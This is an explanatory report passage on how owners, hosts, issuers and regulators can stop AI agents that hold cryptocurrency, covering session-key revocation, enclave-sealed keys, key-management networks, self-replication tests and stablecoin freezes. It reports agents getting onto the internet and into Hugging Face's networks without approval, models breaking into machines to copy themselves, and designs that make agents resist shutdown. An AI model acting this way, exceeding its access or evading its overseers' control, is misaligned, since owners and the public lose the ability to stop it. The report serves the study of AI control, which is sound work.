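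Ethereum's developers plan to build a similar process into the blockchain itself. *EIP-8141* (Buterin, lightclient and colleagues, 2026) proposes frame transactions, each a series of contract calls called frames. In a "verify" frame, the account's own code approves the transaction, and later frames carry it out, so the account no longer needs a bundler or the EntryPoint. Apart from giving this approval, a verify frame can't write to the ledger. An account with a daily limit would therefore have to approve only transactions whose later frames go through a function that records the spending. Frame transactions can also carry an expiry time. If the account's code required one, an agent could no longer save a signed payment and use it weeks later.

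The Ethereum project's page *Hegotá* lists frame transactions as scheduled for the Hegotá upgrade but gives no date. Daodu (2026) expects the upgrade in 2027 and says the specification is still a draft, in *Ethereum's EIP-8141 Would Let You Pay Gas Fees in Stablecoins*. According to Ethereum's *frames-devnet-0 spec*, the first test network was due to start on September 24, 2026. *ERC-8286* (Mishra, Gomes and Forshtat, 2026) is a draft proposal that would let existing accounts built from replaceable modules use the new format. But *Ethereum News* (Francis, 2026) reports that Base, a chain built on top of Ethereum, is pursuing a separate design, so wallets may have to support both formats.

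### What a session key's limits cover

Wallet companies already sell session keys with such limits. ZeroDev's *Permissions (Session Keys)* gives as examples a key that works only with the exchange Uniswap, one that can use up to 1,000 USDC (a dollar stablecoin), and one that expires in three days. Nevermined's *x402 smart accounts* specifies how agents could use session keys to pay for subscriptions and metered services over x402.

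According to thirdweb's *Account Permissions & Session Keys*, an owner must specify which contracts a key may call, and can also set a time window and a maximum amount of the chain's native token per transaction. If the owner doesn't set them, the window is ten years and the maximum is zero.

A maximum of zero blocks only transfers of the native token, which on Ethereum is ether. In a stablecoin payment, the account sends no ether. It calls the stablecoin's contract with a recipient and an amount. If that contract is on the key's list and these three settings are the only limits, the agent can send all of the account's stablecoins to anyone. To prevent this, the account has to check the recipient and amount inside each call. A limit per transaction also doesn't cap the total sent across transactions.

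Marino and Juels mention an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which meant to tip someone 100 dollars' worth of SOL, the native token of the Solana blockchain, and instead sent tokens worth 450,000 dollars. A cap would have prevented this only if it covered the tokens the agent sent. For tokens without a stable price, a cap in dollars also needs a price feed, which an attacker may be able to manipulate. A cap on the number of tokens avoids that problem but lets the agent send more value if the price rises.

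### One revocation, step by step

The firm now notices bad payments and wants to end the session key's authority. Under thirdweb's rules, only an account's administrators can change a key's permissions, and the firm is the only administrator in this example.

The firm signs an instruction to remove the agent's session key and sends it through a bundler or, if the account allows this, as an ordinary transaction. The account checks that the instruction comes from the owner and deletes the key. After that, validation fails for anything signed with the session key, including payments that the agent signed earlier and saved. The account also rejects calls to the same function signed with the session key, so the agent can't restore its own authority or remove the owner's.

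This protection fails if the session key's permissions are too broad. Many accounts accept administrative commands that come from their own address. If the permissions allow calls to any contract, and whoever wrote them forgot to exclude the account itself, the agent could make the account send itself a command that adds the agent as an owner.

The owner's order also shouldn't have to wait behind the agent's payments. If both used a single series of serial numbers, an agent that sent payments quickly could keep invalidating the order by taking the next number first. ERC-4337 lets an account use many separate series and suggests keeping one for administrative operations.

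In one narrow case, the agent's payment can still go through after its key is revoked. If a bundler puts the revocation and the payment into the same bundle, the payment can pass validation before the revocation executes and then execute after it. An account can prevent this by checking the key again at execution.

### Caps, pauses, delays and guardians

Revoking a key is one of the controls that a smart contract's author can write into an account. These controls can freeze money, revoke authority and sometimes correct a mistake, but they can't shut the agent down, because the model runs elsewhere.

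| Control | Who uses it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The contract, automatically | Freezes everything above the cap |
| Recipient list | The contract, automatically | Freezes payments to anyone else |
| Pause | The owner or a guardian | Freezes all payments that the account would make |
| Delay | The contract; the owner or a guardian can cancel | Freezes each payment for a set time |
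| Removal of a session key | The owner | Revokes the agent's authority |
| Replacement of the owner's key | The owner, or several guardians together | Revokes the old owner's authority |
| Code upgrade | The owner | Can freeze, revoke or repair faulty rules |

A paused account can still lose tokens through approvals that the agent granted earlier. Agents often approve another contract, such as an exchange, to take tokens from the account. When the exchange uses that approval, it calls the token's contract directly, so the account's code doesn't run and can't block the transfer. To prevent this, the owner also has to cancel the approvals, so the pause must leave the owner able to act.

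MetaMask's *Use approval revocation permission* describes how a user can let an application cancel token approvals on the user's behalf, for instance during an ongoing exploit. A monitoring service with only this permission could react at night without being able to spend anything. Cancelling an approval before anyone uses it is also one of the few ways to undo something the agent did from inside the account.

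A delay gives the firm another chance to correct a mistake. Suppose payments above 500 dollars must wait 24 hours. At 10 a.m. the agent requests a payment of 20,000 dollars to a stranger. The account records the request but moves no money, and the firm has until 10 a.m. the next day to cancel. If nobody cancels, the stablecoin's contract records the money under the stranger's address, and the account has no function that could take it back. Pausing the account, revoking the key or rewriting the account's code would then affect only the money that remains.

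The delay has to be longer than the longest gap between checks of the queue plus the time needed to get a cancellation into a block. If the firm checks only during office hours, a payment requested at 5 p.m. on Friday has to wait more than 64 hours so that someone can cancel it at 9 a.m. on Monday. A delay that long is unworkable for an agent buying data from a website that expects payment within seconds. A sensible compromise is to let small payments through at once, up to a daily cap that limits the loss, and delay the rest.

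Changes that restrict the agent, such as lowering a cap or removing a key, should take effect immediately, because a delay gives a misbehaving agent more time. Changes that could loosen its limits, such as raising a cap, adding a recipient or upgrading the code, should take effect after a delay, so that the firm can object if a thief is behind the change.

A guardian is a person, company or device with a limited power to intervene. The safest kind can only pause the wallet, so someone who steals its key can interrupt the firm's payments but can't take any money. The damage is smaller still if the pause ends after a few days unless the owner renews it.

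Other guardians can replace a lost or stolen owner key, typically by a vote such as three out of five. Corrupt guardians could use this power to take the account, so many designs impose a waiting period during which the current owner can cancel the replacement. But a thief who has the owner's key can also cancel it, and may empty the account before the period ends. Letting the guardians freeze the account first solves this problem but gives them more power to obstruct an honest owner.

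A code upgrade is the most powerful control because new code can add or remove any of the others. An owner can add a missing pause function, for example, if the account's original author made it upgradeable. Anyone relying on an account's limits therefore needs to know who can upgrade it.

### An upgraded raw-key account still obeys its original key

Many agents already have raw-key accounts. Since May 2025, Ethereum has let the owners of these accounts add smart-account functions without changing address, as proposed in *EIP-7702* (Buterin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024). The owner signs an authorisation with the account's private key, and validators write a pointer to an existing contract into the account. When someone calls the account, validators run that contract's code on the account's behalf. The account can then accept session keys. One of the proposal's examples is a key that may spend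 up to 1% of the balance per day.

However, the original private key keeps all its powers. Ethereum normally rejects transactions signed with the private key of an account that contains code, but EIP-7702 makes an exception for accounts whose code is only a pointer. The holder of the original key can therefore sign an ordinary transfer of all the ether. Validators check the signature without running the wallet code, so the wallet's caps, delays and pause have no effect. The holder can also sign a new authorisation that points the account to different code or clears the pointer.

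If the firm holds the original key and the agent has only a session key, the firm can reliably stop the agent by clearing the pointer, which disables every session key at once. The list of session keys stays in the account's storage, so the old permissions might take effect again if the firm later restores the same code. If the agent has the original key, or could have copied it before the upgrade, the new limits don't bind the agent. In that case, the firm should move the money to a new account with a key that the agent has never held.

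Developers have tried for years to let owners disable the original key. *EIP-5003* (Finlay and Wilson, 2022) proposed placing contract code at a raw-key address, but it has been withdrawn. *EIP-7851* (Guo and Consigny, 2024) would let wallet code permanently stop the original key from sending transactions or changing the pointer.

An early version of EIP-7851 let the owner reactivate the key later. The revised version removed this option because, as Guo (colinlyguo) explained in a forum post, an account whose old key could return would lose its protection against quantum computers. The revised version also had a seven-day waiting period, which the current draft no longer includes.

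EIP-7851 is still a draft, and *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025), which lists changes for the Hegotá upgrade, records it as declined. *EIP-8298* (Guo, Adams and colleagues, 2026), which is still under consideration for that upgrade, proposes an instruction that lets an account adopt the full code of an existing contract instead of a pointer to it. The exception in EIP-7702 would then no longer apply, and the original key could not send transactions or sign a new pointer. *EIP-8164* (Markou and Prestwich, 2026), a draft, would permanently replace the original key with one for a different signature scheme.

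A disabled key could still do damage, because some contracts check signatures themselves. The stablecoin DAI, for example, accepts a signed message that lets someone else spend the signer's tokens. According to the discussion thread for *EIP-8151* (2026), some of these contracts can't be upgraded, so they would keep accepting signatures from a disabled key. The current draft of EIP-8151 would change the function that such contracts use to check signatures, so that it rejects a signature if the signer's address contains full contract code. This fits with the approach in EIP-8298. Beiko and colleagues also list EIP-8151 as under consideration.

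Disabling the original key also carries a risk. Guo and Consigny advise treating the instruction that does this as a wallet's highest privilege. An agent that reached it through a badly written permission could permanently lock out a firm that had kept the original key for emergencies. Once the key was disabled, a bug in the wallet code that stopped the owner from using the wallet would have the same effect, even without an attack.

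### A person, a group, a vote or nobody

The controls described so far are only as reliable as the owner who can use them. The owner is whichever address the account's code names, and that address may belong to a person or to another contract.

**A person** can act fastest because revoking a key takes only their signature, but they must be awake and have their device at hand. Anyone who steals their key can take everything, and if they die without leaving a copy of the key or appointing guardians, nobody can stop the agent.

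**A group of signers**, such as any three of five directors, can still control the wallet if one key is lost or stolen. But all the signers may rely on the same information. In February 2025, thieves altered the web page where signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit reviewed transactions. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer but was actually a change to the wallet's code, and the thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in ether. A group can also set a different threshold for each power. For example, any one director might be able to pause the agent's account, while three must agree to move money or upgrade the code.

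**A token vote** gives control to the holders of a certain token, usually in proportion to the amount they hold. Such votes are slow. In September 2021 a faulty upgrade to the lending service Compound began giving some users far too many tokens. No one could pause the payouts, and a repair had to go through a voting process that took about a week, while tens of millions of dollars were at risk. A faster process can be exploited. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough tokens to control a vote at the stablecoin project Beanstalk, used an emergency procedure to pass a proposal at once, and emptied its reserves. An AI agent with enough money could presumably buy votes against its own suspension, although neither case involved an agent.

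Nobody owns a smart contract if its author gave up all special powers over it or never wrote any into it. The developers of the mixer Tornado Cash gave up control of its main contracts in 2020. The US Treasury sanctioned the service in 2022, but the contracts kept running. A US appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, partly because nobody could own or control these contracts.

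Validators have no discretion to pause a contract that has no stop function. If a regulator sends it a pause command, each correct validator runs the contract's code, finds no function that carries out the command, and records that the call failed. The guarantee that lets a firm rely on its revocation taking effect also ensures that such calls fail.

It is more useful to know whether the agent can change a contract's rules than whether the contract has an owner. An account owned by the agent may have a pause function, but only the agent can use it. The agent can also raise its own caps, add recipients and upgrade the code. If the account has no owner, nobody can change the rules, including the agent. For example, if an ownerless account allows the agent's session key to spend 500 dollars a day until the end of June, the agent can't raise the limit or extend the date. Nobody can revoke the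 key before it expires, and any money left in the account after that may be stuck forever.

### The case for a built-in stop, and against it

Long before AI agents had wallets, Marino and Juels argued that smart contracts should be built so that they can be altered or undone. *Setting Standards for Altering and Undoing Smart Contracts* (2016) proposes standards based on contract law and shows how to implement them in Ethereum contracts. Parties to an ordinary contract can terminate it, modify it or sometimes rescind it, which restores their original positions, and a court can rewrite a contract that fails to express what they agreed. Termination and modification carry over well to smart contracts because they affect what the code does next. Rescission is harder because a contract can return only money it still holds.

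The kill switches that Marino and Juels later proposed for agents' contracts apply the same idea. Gong argues on economic grounds that restricting an agent can make it more useful, because agents are valuable to the extent that people can safely delegate actions to them. A firm that might not otherwise trust an agent with 1,000 dollars may reasonably let it handle 100,000 if the firm can cap and revoke the agent's key.

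The main objection to a stop function is that it gives attackers another target. In March 2021 an attacker used an administrator's stolen key to upgrade the token contract of PAID Network, a project for business agreements, and create nearly 60 million new tokens. The attacker needed the power to upgrade, and a key that could only pause the contract would have been of little use. This is a good reason to separate the power to stop from the power to change or spend.

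Someone can also trigger a stop function by mistake. In November 2017, hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity depended on a shared contract that had no owner. A user claimed ownership of the contract and triggered its self-destruct function, apparently by accident. More than 500,000 ether in those wallets has been stuck ever since. A pause that someone could lift would have locked the ether only temporarily.

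The last objection is that an owner's power to freeze a contract makes the agent's commitments less reliable. Smart contracts are useful to strangers partly because neither side can back out. If an agent locks 400 dollars in a contract that pays a supplier on delivery, the supplier can start work without trusting the agent or its owner. But if the owner can freeze that contract at will, the supplier might deliver and not get paid, so it will either refuse the job or charge more for the risk.

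This objection is strong for contracts that hold money on behalf of two parties but weak for an agent's own wallet, because nobody else has a claim on money the agent hasn't yet committed. A firm can pause that wallet without breaking a promise to anyone. When others rely on a contract, its developer can make the stop apply only to new agreements and let existing ones finish, or give the power to stop the contract to an arbiter both sides accept.

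### A legal duty to include a stop function

European Union law imposes a duty of this kind, but only for smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data. Article 36 of the Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, places the duty on the seller of an application that uses such contracts or, if there is no seller, on whoever deploys them for others as a business. Among other things, the contract must have a mechanism to end continued execution, and functions that can reset or stop it. The responsible party must also assess whether the contract meets the requirements and issue a declaration that it does.

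Article 36 could apply to a smart contract that gives a customer's agent access to a company's data in return for automatic payments. It doesn't cover smart contracts in general, and it excludes both a wallet from which an agent pays suppliers and a pyramid scheme that an agent deploys.

The duty may also be short-lived. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology rules. The duty remains in force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt the deletion and it takes effect.

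## Keys sealed in secure hardware

The owner of a smart account can usually remove an agent's key from it. Some developers instead want an agent to have a key that no person can copy, use or take away. Enclaves make this possible because a program in an enclave can create its own key.

The wallets that Coinbase and MetaMask sell put only the key and a signing program in the enclave. Alqithami recommends this kind of separation for agents that sign without human approval, since the key should stay safe even if an attacker takes over the host's operating system. Because the agent runs outside the enclave, its owner can switch it off as usual. Stopping an agent is harder if it runs inside the enclave with its key.

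### How an agent gets a key that nobody else holds

In 2024, developers from Nous Research, Teleport and Flashbots released TEE_HEE, an early agent of this kind, to post on X and hold ether. They wanted to prove that no human was writing its posts. Promising to forget the account's password would not have helped, because nobody could have verified the promise.

They used Intel's TDX technology, which seals off a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). The setup went as follows:

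1. **Start known code.** The host loads a virtual machine whose source code is public, and the processor computes a hash of it. The machine has no administrator login, so the host can stop it but can't look inside or change anything.
2. **Create the key.** The program generates an Ethereum private key inside the enclave and never sends it out.
3. **Take over an email account.** The developers give the program the password to an email account. The program checks that the account has no recovery options and changes the password to one that only it knows.
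4. **Take over the X account.** The program logs in to X, sets another new password and links the account to the captured email address. It also removes any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, each of which could have let the developers back in.
5. **Attest.** The program obtains a signed statement from the processor, called a quote. This contains the hash of the virtual machine, the name of the X account and information about whether the hardware's security updates are current. Its signatures lead back to a public key belonging to Intel.

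The program requests the quote only after changing the passwords, so a genuine quote containing the account's name shows that the takeover happened.

The blockchain key needed only the second step, because no company can reset it. But it had to be generated inside the enclave, so that the developers never had a chance to copy it.

### What an attestation proves

Anyone can build the virtual machine from the public source code, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the quote. If the hashes match and the signatures are valid, that code ran on a genuine Intel processor. A program can also include its public key in the quote. Outsiders then know that any message signed with the corresponding private key came from that program, as long as the code never reveals the private key.

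Somebody still has to read the code. TEE_HEE's program was set to print its account credentials to a log seven days after launch, so that the developers could recover the account or pass it to another AI. Someone who verified the signatures without reading the code would not have known that the agent's exclusive control lasted only a week.

Outsiders learn very little from the hash if a company keeps its code secret. Allen and colleagues describe a possible remedy, in which a language model inside an enclave inspects the secret code and publishes a score together with the code's hash. Customers could then use the hash to link the score to a running agent without seeing its code. It is still unknown whether the model would catch code written to deceive it.

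TEE_HEE's quote also covered only part of the agent, because the enclave held its memory and control program but not its language model. The program sent prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and the developers acknowledged that they were trusting it to do so faithfully. Anyone who could alter the model's answers on the way back could have determined what the agent posted without breaking into the enclave. Some newer graphics processors have their own enclaves, so developers can now run the model in an enclave too.

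Attestation also relies on intact hardware. In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeat enclave protections on widely used server processors and in some cases let an attacker forge attestations. An operator who claims to have no access to an agent's key might therefore have it. But these attacks are not a dependable way to stop an agent, because they require skill and possession of the right machine, and anyone who has the machine can turn it off.

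### The host can cut the power

Allen and colleagues distinguish confidentiality, integrity (the program runs as written) and availability (it keeps running). Enclaves can provide the first two but can't guarantee availability, because the host can cut an enclave's power, disconnect it from the internet or refuse to restart it. TEE_HEE's developers noted that they could "pull the power plug" on the one machine that ran their agent. Blockchains provide integrity and availability but don't keep secrets by default.

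If the enclave has the only copy of the key, shutting it down also freezes the money. Suppose an agent's sealed key controls a raw-key account with $100,000 in ether. If the key exists only in the machine's working memory, it disappears when the power goes off, and nobody can move the ether again. Some enclaves can save an encrypted copy that only the same program on the same processor can open. Restarting the machine then restores the agent's access to the money, but if the processor breaks, the money is permanently lost.

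A firm can avoid this by keeping the money in a smart account and giving the enclave only a session key. The firm can then revoke the key without the host's help, and if the enclave stops working, the firm loses the agent but keeps the 100,000 dollars.

The host also controls what goes into the enclave. It can delay messages, including an owner's order to stop, and it may be able to restart the program with an old copy of its memory. The restored agent might then pay a supplier twice or resume work that its owner had cancelled. One defence is to record a hash of each new version of the memory on a blockchain. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design for agents that carry out a dead person's wishes, uses a standard that does this so that nobody can silently delete or roll back an agent's memories.

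### Moving the key to another machine

Designers who want an agent to survive the loss of its host need a backup of the key and a way to find another computer. A key-management network can supply the backup. This is a group of machines that together store the agent's key, often as threshold shares, or can compute it again from a master secret. If the host fails, recovery works roughly like this:

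1. Someone starts the agent's program in an enclave on another machine.
2. The new enclave creates a temporary pair of keys for encryption and obtains a quote that contains the public one.
3. The network verifies the quote and checks that the program's hash is on a list of approved versions.
4. The network encrypts the agent's key with the temporary public key and sends it over.
5. The new enclave decrypts the key, loads the agent's saved memory and carries on with the same accounts.

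Neither host sees the key, but the network releases it to any machine that presents an attestation quote that appears valid. A forged quote could therefore expose a key that the original host had protected well.

The replacement computer can come from an open market. In a decentralised physical infrastructure network, many independent owners rent out hardware, and smart contracts match them with customers and handle payment. One of these networks, Phala, rents out enclaves. Hu and Long also mention Venice.ai, which accepts cryptocurrency for access to language models and doesn't require an account. An agent with money can therefore buy computing power without a bank or an identity document. It can't order a replacement after its only machine has failed, so it needs a second copy on standby or someone else to restart it.

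Each software update has a new hash, which someone must add to the list of approved versions. A person who can do this alone can approve a program that sends all the agent's money to a human, start it in an enclave and have it get the key from the network, all without a break-in. The same person can remove the current version from the list, which stops any replacement from getting the key. A copy that is already running would keep working until its machine stopped.

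If nobody can change the list, an attacker can't take over the agent this way, but the developer can't fix a dangerous bug either. A developer who seals an agent and gives up the power to approve new code can't reverse that decision when something goes wrong.

### Who can still stop the agent

*Sovereign Agents* describes six layers that such an agent depends on: the physical network, internet protocols, the blockchain, the compute market, the enclave and the agent's own software. It argues that the agent inherits resistance to shutdown from each layer but remains vulnerable to a failure at any of them.

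The agent needs a machine, a model, a key and money all at the same time, so someone can stop it by taking away any one of these for which it has no substitute. For example, if an agent has 50 possible hosts but only one model supplier, someone can stop it by persuading that supplier to cut it off.

| Who | What they can do | How the agent could continue |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Cut the power or the connection | Another host, if a copy of the key survives |
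| The compute market | Refuse the agent's jobs | Another market or an ordinary cloud company |
| The key-management network | Refuse to give a replacement the key | Only on machines that already have the key |
| Whoever approves new code | Replace the program or take the key | Not at all, if the replacement takes the money and the old copy is off |
| The model supplier | Refuse to answer | Another supplier, or a model that the agent runs itself |
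| The chipmaker | Withdraw the certificates behind attestation | Hardware from another maker, if the network accepts it |
| The people who fund it | Stop paying | Its own earnings or new donors |

*Sovereign Agents* points out that a chipmaker can't remotely access an enclave. Withdrawing the chipmaker's certificates would only prevent replacement enclaves from proving to the network that they are genuine, and it would also affect every other customer with the same processors.

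The host has the simplest way to stop the agent but may not know what it is hosting. On a compute market, a machine's owner can't inspect the program inside an enclave, so someone has to work out which of perhaps thousands of machines is running the agent. If the agent pays for computing power from a known address, the public ledger shows which market received the money, and that market's operator may know which host was assigned.

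*Sovereign Agents* notes that regulators could identify and punish the person who launched an agent and still be unable to stop it. That person may also have died or lost the relevant keys. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a standard that requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner and a designated heir, and then look for ways around it. In the last one, the agent hires people to pose as its owner and inherits itself.

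Hu and Fangting also point out that an agent stops when it can't pay for its next transaction, but anyone can restart it years later by sending it funds. For an agent in an enclave, this would work only if a copy of the key still existed and a host was willing to run the old program. Cutting off an agent's money is therefore a reasonable way to shut it down, but making the shutdown permanent requires a further step, such as destroying the stored key.

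### What happened in Spore.fun

The Phala team launched Spore.fun in December 2024 as a public experiment with agents that had to pay for their own survival. Hu and Rong (2025) studied the experiment in *Spore in the Wild*, using 17,214 posts by the original agent, blockchain records and two interviews with the developers.

Each agent ran in a Phala enclave, issued its own token and was supposed to pay for its computing power from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached 500,000 dollars, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token missed that target by a deadline, such as 14 days, the agent had to destroy itself.

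The original agent had two child agents, named Adam and Eve. The third generation had six agents, the fourth had four and the fifth had one. By May 2025 all 13 descendants were gone, while the original was still running with about $114,000 in its wallet.

Hu and Rong report no case of anyone breaking into an enclave to end an agent, but the agents depended on a volatile market and on the project's own rules. Automated traders bought up new tokens the moment they appeared, which drove away other buyers. X limited how often the agents could post and could suspend their accounts at any time. People also found that they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it the same phrase many times, because the agent stored every message it received.

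Adam and Eve started with identical code, so an attestation would have shown the same program for both. After two weeks of different conversations, Adam rejected a proposal to let humans help design its offspring, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the difference to the agents' memories and to randomness in the model. An owner who checks an agent's code before launch therefore learns little about what the agent will do a month later.

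The two accounts of who could stop these agents contradict each other. *Sovereign Agents*, which Hu and Rong also wrote, says even the original developers couldn't terminate them. But the case study says the developers had a "kill switch" and could end any agent at will. The case study is more convincing because it draws on interviews with the developers. They also rewrote the launch procedure between generations to keep the automated traders out. People who can change the program that new agents run have considerable control over a supposedly independent population, even if they can't read its keys.

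### Four levels of independence

An agent that keeps itself running on one machine with its own money is still fairly easy to stop. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels through which agents could become more independent.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Use tools while a person pays the bills | End the process or revoke its credentials |
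| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shut down its machine or an account it depends on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also rewrite its code and strategy when blocked | Remove the copies while they adapt to each countermeasure |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected income at least covers its costs for the model, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite a developer whose agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or 168 dollars a week. These figures come from different systems, but they suggest an agent might already break even on simple work, with little to spare.

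For better-paid work, Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In its first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Agents did well at narrower tasks such as writing code, but often failed to deliver complete work in fields such as 3D modelling and architectural design. Those results are more than a year old, and Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures an agent's income and costs together. Without one, it is hard to tell whether any agent has reached level 2.

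At level 3, Qu and colleagues compare the rate at which copies appear with the rate at which people remove them. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts a new one every five days and lasts ten days before someone shuts it down. The population then grows by about 10% a day, though it may still die out early by chance. If copies start and fail independently, the probability of this is the removal rate divided by the copying rate, raised to the power of the number of copies. That is one half for a single copy but only about 0.1% for ten, so acting within the first few days would be far more effective than acting later.

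In practice, copies may not fail independently. If they all use the same model supplier, one decision by that supplier can stop every copy, however fast they multiply. The same is true if they all get their key from one network or draw on one wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the first agents of this kind to share a wallet with their developer, because developers will want some of the profits. A developer could then withdraw the money and leave the copies unable to pay for anything, so early versions may be easier to stop than later ones.

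### Whether agents can copy themselves

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restricted environment and copy itself. In their survey, updated in August 2026, they write that current models still could not copy themselves onto outside infrastructure, citing tests from 2025.

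Those tests included *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute described progress on these skills in late 2025, though only in controlled, simplified environments.

In a later test, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and install a working copy of a language model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for a model from the same company nine months older. Claude's maker keeps Claude's weights (the numbers that make up the model) on the company's own computers, so Claude copied a freely available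 model instead of itself.

Freely available models have copied themselves, the best of them in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, one of these models spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours. Each copy launched the next attack, and no human intervened after the first instruction.

These results are strong evidence that models can carry out the technical steps, but not that an agent could keep running in the real world. Each target machine had a single flaw that was fairly easy to exploit and no defenders, and the researchers supplied the expensive processors that the copies needed. The researchers also told the models to do this, so the tests didn't measure whether a model would try it on its own.

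*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) still called the evidence on self-replication speculative and conflicting in October. That judgement rested on two studies from 2025 and now looks too cautious about whether agents can copy themselves. It is still fair about the other abilities involved, since no test has shown an agent acquiring resources, avoiding detection and sustaining itself over a long period.

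According to Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, in 2026 agents in an OpenAI test environment got onto the internet and into the networks of the AI company Hugging Face without any human's approval. But their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, and the agents did not try to copy them or find other computers to run on. OpenAI could therefore have ended the episode by switching off its own hardware.

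Sealing the key makes it less useful for an agent to copy itself. A copy on a hacked machine can't obtain the key from a key-management network, because it can't show that it is running approved code in a genuine enclave. The original could send money to a new address for the copy, but only within its account's limits. An owner can therefore limit how much money escaped copies start with by combining an enclave with a capped smart account.

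### Who could intervene

Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down an unstoppable agent on infrastructure where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. They discuss spending caps and automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent after unusual payments, but someone who wants an unstoppable agent will leave these out.

Other proposals focus on what the agent has to buy. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for programs that rent computers in unusual patterns, and requiring a human to verify some purchases. Hyperdimensional proposes permanent identifiers for agents, so that companies could refuse service to those known to have committed crimes. It also argues that nobody should be able to rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. The essay opposes a complete ban on self-supporting agents, arguing that a ban would leave them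 with only illegal ways to earn money.

Qu and colleagues doubt that such controls can prevent these agents altogether, because an agent refused by one provider can move to another company or country. But Hyperdimensional notes that a large language model, unlike most software, is expensive to run, so every copy needs suitable hardware and someone to pay for it. How much this helps depends on how many owners of that hardware would have to cooperate. The most successful self-copying model in Air and colleagues' tests needed only one data-centre graphics processor, which both small and large hosting companies can supply.

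## Freezes by token issuers and validators

A sealed agent's money is an entry in records that other people maintain, and some of them can block it without access to the agent's key, machine or model. The issuer of a stablecoin can block the agent's tokens. On some blockchains, the validators or a small council can block other assets too.

### The deny list in a stablecoin's contract

A stablecoin's issuer writes the smart contract that records who owns how many tokens. The two largest stablecoins, Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT, both have a deny list in this contract. Circle freezes an address in three steps:

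1. **Decide.** Circle receives a court order, a sanctions notice or some other reason to block the address.
2. **List.** Circle signs a transaction, with a key reserved for this purpose, that adds the address to the list.
3. **Enforce.** From then on, the contract rejects every transfer in which the sender or the recipient is on the list. Validators run this check like any other code.

The tokens stay at the address until Circle removes that address from the list. Tether's contract on Ethereum checks only the sender, so a frozen address can still receive USDT. Tether can also destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue new ones to somebody else. If the firm's agent sent 20,000 USDT to a stranger, Tether could correct the payment as long as the stranger had not yet moved the tokens. Nobody could do this from the firm's account.

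The contract checks only addresses, so a freeze works equally well whether the agent has a raw key, a session key, a threshold share or a key sealed in an enclave. It also blocks everyone else who uses the address. If Circle froze the firm's smart account to stop the agent, the firm couldn't move its own USDC either, so a firm that can still revoke the session key should do that instead. Issuer freezes are more useful when the owner has lost control of the agent or is the one who needs to be stopped.

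### How much issuers freeze, and how fast

According to the analytics company AMLBot, Tether froze about $3.3 billion in USDT at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025. Circle froze about $109 million in USDC at 372 addresses over the same period. Tether often freezes funds when police ask, while Circle generally waits until the law requires it, which probably explains much of the thirtyfold difference in value.

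A freeze has to reach the chain before the agent's next payment. Tether is especially weak here because several of its signers must approve a freeze on the chain, where anyone can see the first approval. A program that watches the ledger can react to it within seconds. AMLBot described one case on the blockchain Tron in which 44 minutes passed between the first signature and the last, and it estimated in 2025 that about $78 million had escaped during such gaps since 2017. Thieves can also empty an account faster than most issuers can consider a request to freeze it. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) recounts the theft of about $285 million from the exchange Drift in twelve minutes on April 1, 2026.

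The largest test so far followed the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026. Colliander (2026) reported in *Domstol fryser miljarder efter historiens största kryptokupp* that Binance traced the money to around 26,000 addresses. An agent could scatter its money in the same way because new addresses are free, and an issuer would have to find and list each one.

By December 1, Binance had recovered or frozen about $2.86 billion, or 45% of the total, according to Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026). Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) reported that 18 firms, including Circle, held roughly $2.85 billion, and that issuers and custodians wanted a formal legal basis before returning it. A court in Abu Dhabi issued an order in November and then set a six-week deadline for the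 handover. The 18 firms had frozen the assets within three weeks of the theft but still held most of them more than a month after it. Basis Desk's articles are AI-generated under a human editor, but Colliander independently reports the theft and the November order.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

Under the US GENIUS Act of July 2025, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it has the technology to comply with lawful orders to seize, freeze or burn tokens or prevent their transfer, and does comply with them. An order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. The Act takes effect on January 18, 2027 at the latest.

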